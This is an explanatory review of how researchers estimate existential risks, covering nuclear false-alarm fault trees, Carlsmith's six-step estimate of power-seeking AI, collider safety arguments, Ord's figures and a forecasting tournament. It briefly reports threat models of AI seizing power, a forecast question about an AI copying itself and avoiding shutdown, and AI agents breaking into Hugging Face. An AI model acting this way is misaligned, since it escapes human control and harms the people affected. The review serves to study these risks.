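Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, but researchers can infer little about the risk from so short a record, and the record for advanced AI is even shorter. To estimate such risks, they often split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. Useful records exist for some steps, such as false alarms of missile attack, but others have never happened, so modellers have to guess their probability.

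### Ten ways to produce a number

Beard and colleagues sorted the available methods into ten groups and rated each on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Handling of uncertainty includes whether the method shows how uncertain its answer is. Accessibility is whether a small research group could afford to use it, and usefulness is whether policymakers could trust the result and act on it.

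| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also handle causes that affect each other | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
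| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give better forecasters more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

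The ratings are informal, and Beard and colleagues do not think any method is best for every purpose. But the methods that small groups can easily use are mostly the weak ones. Of the sources they reviewed, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without a specific model or data behind it.

People who use the same model can still reach very different estimates. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium on experiments that could create pandemic viruses, estimated the risk by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread. Ron Fouchier, who had done such experiments on flu, used the same simple model, but his estimate differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

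Beard and colleagues mainly object that people in the field keep citing poor estimates when better ones exist. For example, one widely cited figure for supervolcanoes is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Many researchers also give a single number without a range or a clear account of their reasoning. Beard and colleagues suspect that these researchers are protecting their reputations, since a range can look less credible than a precise figure and critics can attack published reasoning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does better by stating separately how likely something is and how confident its authors are.

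Replying in *Futures*, which had published the review, Baum pointed out that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on both the chance that an event happens and the chance that it is severe enough to count. Estimating each requires different evidence. A specialist in missile warning systems may know a lot about how a war could start but nothing about whether the survivors could feed themselves.

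Baum also argued that better estimates generally take more work, and that many decisions do not need a probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off between quality and ease but thought the field could easily improve on both. They seem to be right, because adding a range to an estimate takes almost no extra work. They also questioned whether "existential catastrophe" is a purely factual term, and stressed that the right kind of estimate depends on its context. The exchange did not settle those points, but neither side defended the field's usual practice.

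### From a false alarm to a nuclear war

A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. If several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several routes would be enough, the analyst adds up how often each is likely to occur. Engineers use the technique to study accidents in complex systems such as nuclear power plants.

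Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used a fault tree to estimate how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles in the mistaken belief that it was already under attack. The American warning system has four main steps:

1. A satellite or radar seems to detect a missile, and operators check the signal. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983.
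2. A different type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, so officers hold a "threat assessment conference". There were two of these in each of three years, and none in the other four.
3. If the officers are confident enough, they brief the president. No false alarm is known to have got this far in the United States.
4. The president decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles can disrupt a response.

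The public data cover only seven years and stop at the point where the danger becomes serious. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Russia's system works in roughly the same way and that the rate of alarms has changed little since the early 1980s.

In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached Russia's leaders, who did not launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of no other case like it. To estimate the chance that such an alarm would lead to a launch in quiet times, they first treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then updated on that one case, which gave an average of one in three. They had no comparable case from a crisis, so for crises they kept the starting assumption, which has an average of one in two.

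A simplified version of the calculation for quiet times shows how the steps fit together. Six serious alarms in seven years is about 0.86 a year, or 1.7 for the two countries together. At that rate there would have been about 63 between 1975, when the current systems came into use, and 2012. If none of the 63 had reached a leader, the same statistical rule would give the next one a 1 in 65 chance of doing so:

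1.7 alarms a year × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.9% a year

The full model has a separate branch for crises, when officers might treat a signal from one sensor as enough evidence of an attack and leaders would be more willing to believe it. With average inputs, the two countries would spend about 14 hours a year in crisis, yet crises account for roughly half the total risk. Another branch covers a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but it adds little to the total.

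Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs to reflect their uncertainty. The average result was a 2% chance of mistaken launch each year, and the median was 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ranged from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold difference. If leaders would never believe an alarm in quiet times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

These figures exclude deliberate attacks, unauthorised launches and wars between other countries. They are also not estimates of extinction risk, which would require Baum's second probability. The absence of a mistaken launch over the 37 years is a weak check on the model, because it is strong evidence only against average risks above about 8% a year.

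The model is more informative about how to reduce the risk. A missile from a submarine near the coast could leave a leader almost no time to decide. Under the model's central assumption, a false signal takes 3.5 minutes on average to clear up. The chance that it remains unexplained after *w* minutes is exp(−*w* ÷ 3.5), which is 100% with no time to wait and about 1% after 16 minutes. If both countries credibly kept their submarines far from each other's shores, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. The exact figures are doubtful, but we don't need to know the total risk to see that extra decision time would reduce it.

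The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report by an American expert committee, similarly suggests that answering narrow questions may be more useful to decision-makers than estimating the overall risk. For example, analysts can test whether a communications link works, but can only guess what a president would do in the last five minutes.

### How close was a near miss?

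The 1995 rocket shows why near misses are hard to count. Leaders could have launched and did not, so Barrett and colleagues' rule lowers the chance of launch from one in two to one in three. But the rocket also caused a false alarm that reached those leaders. If one of the 63 alarms in the simplified calculation had reached a leader, the chance of the next one doing so would be 2 in 65, and the yearly risk would double to about 1.8%.

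Historians also disagree about what happened in some incidents. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for launch, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow it. By other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm him down, and the crew never came close to firing.

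*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start and collects 60 historical incidents, perhaps the largest such dataset at the time. It gives no probability, because that would have required judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree even about whether any came close.

Other researchers have been less cautious. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, concluded that the chance of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been more than 50%, or about 1% a year if the risk was constant. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, also estimated about 1% a year, for a full-scale war. He reasoned that 10% a year was too high, because the world would then have had less than 1 chance in 500 of avoiding war for 60 years. He thought 0.1% was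 too low, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a war.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman's earlier work. Their figure also covers only mistaken launches, while his covers every cause of full-scale war. Hellman's lower limit is mostly an appeal to intuition, and someone who believes nuclear deterrence is very stable could accept 0.1% without contradicting any evidence.

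### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Researchers can use the same arithmetic for AI, but without any equivalent of the alarm records. The best-known example is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), which he released as a finished paper in 2022, he estimated a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

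| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and is capable enough to gain real power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

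0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Small changes in the probability of each step change the result a lot. A six-step estimate comes to 26% if each step has an 80% chance, but 5% if each has a 60% chance. Few people could reliably tell an 80% chance from a 60% chance for something that has never happened. Someone who now treats Carlsmith's first two steps as certain, and keeps his other figures, would get about 10%. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10% by May 2022.

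Listing more steps also tends to lower the estimate, because people rarely give any step a probability as high as 99%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". In an often-cited 2015 article, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump's win doesn't by itself show that 2% was too low, but a candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chances at the later ones should be well above even.

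The same problem can arise with AI. Suppose it is equally likely that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. The average for each step is 50%:

- Multiplying the averages: 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%
- Averaging the two cases: (0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶) ÷ 2 ≈ 27%

Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having occurred. In practice, he had to imagine a world in which several worrying things had already happened and judge how much that should change his view of the next one, and it is easy to adjust too little.

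How someone divides up the problem can also push the estimate up or down. Carlsmith listed six things that must happen for a catastrophe to occur. A pessimist could instead list six things that must go right for humanity to stay safe, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the chance of disaster is 74%. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related objection, that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident. Carlsmith had suggested adding only a percentage point or two for scenarios that did not fit his six steps.

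Others think multiplying averages makes the risk look too high. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay for an FTX Future Fund competition, Bates argued that averages mislead when people's estimates for a step differ by a factor of ten or more. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI was 1.6%, and he concluded that the actual risk is probably below 3%.

Even if that is true, it may be the wrong figure to base a decision on. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. A typical value, the geometric mean, is 1%. But the chance of disaster is the ordinary average, about 5%, and a funder should use that figure to calculate expected deaths. Bates's approach usefully shows that a minority of pessimistic assumptions can produce a worrying average, but the average still matters if those assumptions might be right.

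### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a very careful calculation can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters so much for tiny probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the total probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

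The vertical bar means "given". A safety report usually supplies only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that disaster would have a one in a thousand chance if it were:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the calculation ten times more precise would hardly help.

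An error rate of one in a thousand is not unusually high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know a mistake could kill someone.

They divide the possible mistakes into three kinds:

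- The background theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
- The model may leave something out. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.
- The calculation may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

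Checking the arithmetic again would not have helped Kelvin, and a better theory would not have saved the spacecraft.

### The safety of particle colliders

Particle colliders are a good test of this reasoning because physicists have estimated that the danger is extremely low. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. One influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year.

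That analysis had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one. If the chance of disaster given a mistake were 1 in 1,000, the formula would give a yearly risk of about 3 in a million, 1,500 times the published limit.

Ord and colleagues also cite what they call a demonstrated flaw in the collider's safety case, which relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for observation selection effects. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. If Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, this was not a flaw and the correction was mistaken. Either way, experts made an error in an argument about existential risk.

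The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied with three lines of defence:

1. According to several theories, such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably also keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes like this without harming the Earth.
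3. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or grow so fast that similar black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues regard this as much stronger than one long chain of reasoning, because each defence matters only if the previous ones fail. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The true figure would be higher because the defences are not completely independent, since the same physicists wrote them and used some of the same physics in each.

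Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk in Oxford. Such a figure can't be taken literally, because the chance that the physics behind it is wrong must be far greater.

Ord and colleagues also calculated how safe the LHC would have to be. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that might kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the second part of the formula must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low, and said the safety report should not be the last word. The LHC started up anyway and has done no harm, but a few years of safe operation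 cannot rule out risks this small.

### Is the correction guesswork too?

The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has much idea what value to give it, yet the answer depends heavily on it. In their example, with a reported risk of one in a billion and a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the results are:

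| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A physicist could reasonably choose the last row, because a mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and most strange ideas about how the world might end are false. Ord and colleagues accept this for everyday actions such as dropping a pencil, since nobody has a plausible account of how that could destroy the Earth, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Colliders are different because physicists themselves had described ways they might destroy the Earth, but that isn't enough to decide whether to use a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

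*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a general defence of such rough figures. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people must decide using whatever judgements they have. This is a good reason not to ignore the second part of the formula, but it does not make any particular guess reliable.

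The correction is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny probability is unreliable than for finding a better estimate. Even a very small chance of error means that an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ can't be trusted, whatever the correct figure is. For a risk of several per cent, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw makes almost no difference.

But arguments about AI and nuclear war are much more likely to be flawed than that. If there is an even chance that Carlsmith's six steps are the wrong way to think about AI, the risk in that case gets half the weight in the final estimate. It could push the total up or down, and researchers can't find it by multiplying the six steps more carefully. They still have to ask people what they think it is.

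## How good are experts and forecasters at judging these risks?

People who estimate existential risks often disagree by a factor of ten or more, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. Researchers can still study how people reach their estimates, whether debate narrows their disagreements, and how well the same people predict smaller events.

### Toby Ord's estimates

Ord's *The Precipice* gives the best-known estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. These estimates are one informed person's judgement.

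| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
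| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

If the causes are independent, the separate figures combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total. The first four rows account for nearly all of the 18%.

Ord started with a rough impression of each risk and adjusted it to fit the scientific evidence. He also assumed that people would make serious efforts to reduce the risks, and without those efforts he would have put the total about twice as high. Someone could therefore agree with him about how dangerous a technology is but give a different estimate because they expect governments to respond better or worse.

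Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, found this surprisingly precise. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he pointed out that scientists have good data and models for asteroids but not for many of the other risks. The risk from AI can't be 100 times higher than Ord's 1 in 10, but it could be 100 times lower. Aird also found it unclear whether the AI figure covers only systems that seize control, which Ord concentrates on, or also deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power, which he mentions.

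Other people's estimates vary widely. In a survey at the 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. The philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk this century at 1%. James Fodor, a critic of Ord, estimated a 0.0002% chance of extinction from engineered pandemics over 100 years. Ord's figure is more than 10,000 times higher, though it also covers permanent collapse. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called his 10% estimate for AI "kind of a random number". Aird warns that many of these people had probably seen each other's numbers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

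In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed what had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, which meant the risk had been lower all along. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was about to expire.

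Ord saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none of the risks had changed enough to matter. One of his more hopeful points about AI, that language models were not inherently agents, has since weakened. He expected that people could build agents from them, and companies have now built many, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

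### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose leaders include the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, collected estimates from a larger group. It recruited 80 experts, including about 30 on AI, 14 on biological risks and 13 on nuclear weapons. It also recruited 89 "superforecasters", people identified in Tetlock's earlier tournaments as unusually accurate on short-term questions, such as who would win a foreign election.

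The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages, which Karger described in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They compared their reasoning and could revise their forecasts.
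3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to discuss their differences.
4. Each team read another team's forecasts and could revise its own again.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000.

Organisers of a forecasting tournament normally pay people for accuracy, but they can't wait until 2100 to do so. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored better the more accurate those predictions were. The institute also gave prizes for good written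 explanations.

Someone who thought the risk from AI was 5% could say so and still score well by correctly predicting that most superforecasters would say less than 1%. The method rewards understanding other people's views, which may go along with good judgement but is not the same thing. Rose Hadshar, who helped the institute write up its results on AI, notes that the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

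### Where the two groups differed

The table shows each group's median estimates for 2100. "Specialists" are experts on the risk in question, except in the first row, where the term means all the experts.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
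| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was six times the superforecasters' estimate, but their estimate of the risk of catastrophe was only about twice as high. For nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

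The widest gap, a factor of 100, was over extinction from engineered pathogens. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only 7 of the 14 biological experts completed the final survey, so this comparison is weak. The institute had kept the question out of the main tournament because it feared that discussing it might give someone dangerous ideas.

Experts were gloomier than forecasters about some risks, but both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes, excluding disease, at about 0.004%. People can estimate those risks from long records, and the groups disagreed most about risks that have no such records.

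Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, as Ord does, but the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of catastrophe. Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's potential, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about 7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The difference in definitions is probably too small to explain such a large reversal. A funder choosing between biosecurity and nuclear work would reach opposite conclusions depending on which figures they used.

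The groups agreed more about where resources should go. Both gave the largest share to AI when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in their final answer to a different question, about how to divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on prevention.

### Four months of debate

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side changed the other's views much, although both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views and felt freer to do this when nobody could soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the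 distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) also described practical obstacles, including hasty notes, slow replies and large teams of mostly anonymous strangers. One said they had never seen a discussion in written comment threads change both people's views. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

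The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with a smaller group of 22 people with opposing views on AI. This was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute reports that the concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger told Rodriguez that by the end they understood each other's arguments but had barely converged.

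They also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might settle the dispute. Karger said that the best of these would, on average, narrow the initial gap of about 25 percentage points by only about 1 point. One question was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

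The two groups were much closer on other questions. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a disaster that at least halved the population within the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well.

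Views about AI only partly explain the disagreement, because tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks. This suggests that participants disagree more generally about how fragile the world is, and new evidence about AI alone is unlikely to resolve that.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

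| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together the results favour the experts, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying those ratios. Multiplying them would be valid only if the results were independent, and the same rapid progress in language models lies behind all four.

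The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

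Later evidence on AI also favours the experts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd expects faster progress than most people do, but he had predicted that AI would score 32% on a very hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

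If superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, their estimates of extinction risk may also be too low. The superforecasters who answered the institute's survey after the tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. They raised it to 1% when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The AI experts went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Correcting the superforecasters' timing would therefore raise their estimate more than fourfold, but the experts' estimate on the same assumption would still be six times as high.

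Some of that gap may come from different expectations about how AI will affect society. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%.

Nobody yet knows whether people who forecast well two years ahead also forecast well to the end of the century. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so identifying the best short-term forecasters would not settle who is right about extinction. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Big Think reports that it will take 10 to 20 years even to begin to learn whether short-term and long-term accuracy are related.

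The Forecasting Research Institute has also started to survey a panel of 339 experts about AI roughly once a month. The panel should provide a much longer record of forecasts, but a record of short-term forecasts can't show who is right about extinction.

### Why rare events are so hard to score

When probabilities are small, waiting for more results does little to show which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many similar events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. An event that happens favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1, while one that doesn't happen favours the second by only 99.9 to 99, or about 1.009 to 1.

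A reasonable standard of proof might be a likelihood ratio of 20, meaning that the results are 20 times as probable under one forecaster's figures as under the other's. If 1% is correct, about 2.1 of every 210 events will happen on average:

10^2.1 × (0.99 ÷ 0.999)^207.9 ≈ 126 × 0.15 ≈ 19

It therefore takes about 210 independent, comparable events to reach the standard, or about 445 if 0.1% is correct. If the true chance is 1%, there is still a 12% chance that none of the 210 events will happen, and the results would then favour the wrong forecaster by almost 7 to 1.

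In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024, and the nuclear experts gave 2%. No such attack happened, which favours the superforecasters by 98.5 to 98, or about 1.005 to 1, and so provides practically no evidence about which group forecasts better.

Researchers can't observe 210 extinctions, so they would have to use smaller disasters. Those are rarely independent, because one pandemic or world war affects many countries at once. Someone who predicts regional epidemics well may also be no better than anyone else at judging whether a virus could kill everybody.

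People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought experts and superforecasters would be less sensitive to the wording. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

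### Who chooses to give estimates

People who think a risk is large are more likely to make a career of studying it. Imagine 1,000 students who honestly estimate the risk from AI, with a median of 1%. If the 50 with the highest estimates become AI safety researchers, a later survey of "experts" might find a median of 20% even though no one has learned anything new about AI.

Recruitment for the tournament probably strengthened this effect. The institute found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Williams warns that the biological experts, eight of whom were graduate students, were not a representative sample of their field.

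Selection can't explain all the concern about AI, though. A 2017 survey covered researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and most of these researchers had no connection with existential risk research. It found an estimated 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The survey did not limit the outcome to this century, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

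Superforecasters are a selected group as well. They earned the title on questions about the next year or two, and over such short periods it is often right to assume that little will change. The same habit would make someone slow to recognise an unprecedented change, and their forecasts about AI are consistent with this. Other forecasters with good records are more worried. Users of the website Metaculus put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' figure.

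### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, professionals had led by 20 points.

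As with superforecasters, nobody knows whether AI systems' skill on short-term questions carries over to extinction. AI systems can answer thousands of questions about rare events in a day, which would make a test with 210 events much cheaper to run, but researchers would still have to wait to see which events happen. The systems were also probably trained on Ord's table and the tournament's results, so if they produce similar numbers, they may only be repeating them.

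## Has the research changed what governments do, and was its advice sound?

Governments now write about existential risk in laws and official reports, but they have seldom given anyone a budget or a binding duty to reduce it. The clearest exceptions are asteroid defence, which astronomers began before existential risk research was a field, and AI, where several governments have recently passed rules with penalties.

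### Asteroids, the best-managed risk

Scientists know roughly how often asteroids hit the Earth, because they can study old craters and survey the sky. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, estimates that an object about 30 m across, large enough to devastate a city, hits about once a century. One about 300 m across, which could devastate a country, hits about every 100,000 years, and one about 3 km across, which would do damage worldwide, hits about every 10 million years.

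In 1992 astronomers proposed a systematic search for near-Earth asteroids, and politicians took more interest after fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in 1994. Under pressure from Congress, NASA set a goal in 1998 of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across within ten years. It reached the target a few years late. In 2005 Congress ordered it to find 90% of those larger than 140 m by 2020, but NASA had found fewer than half by then.

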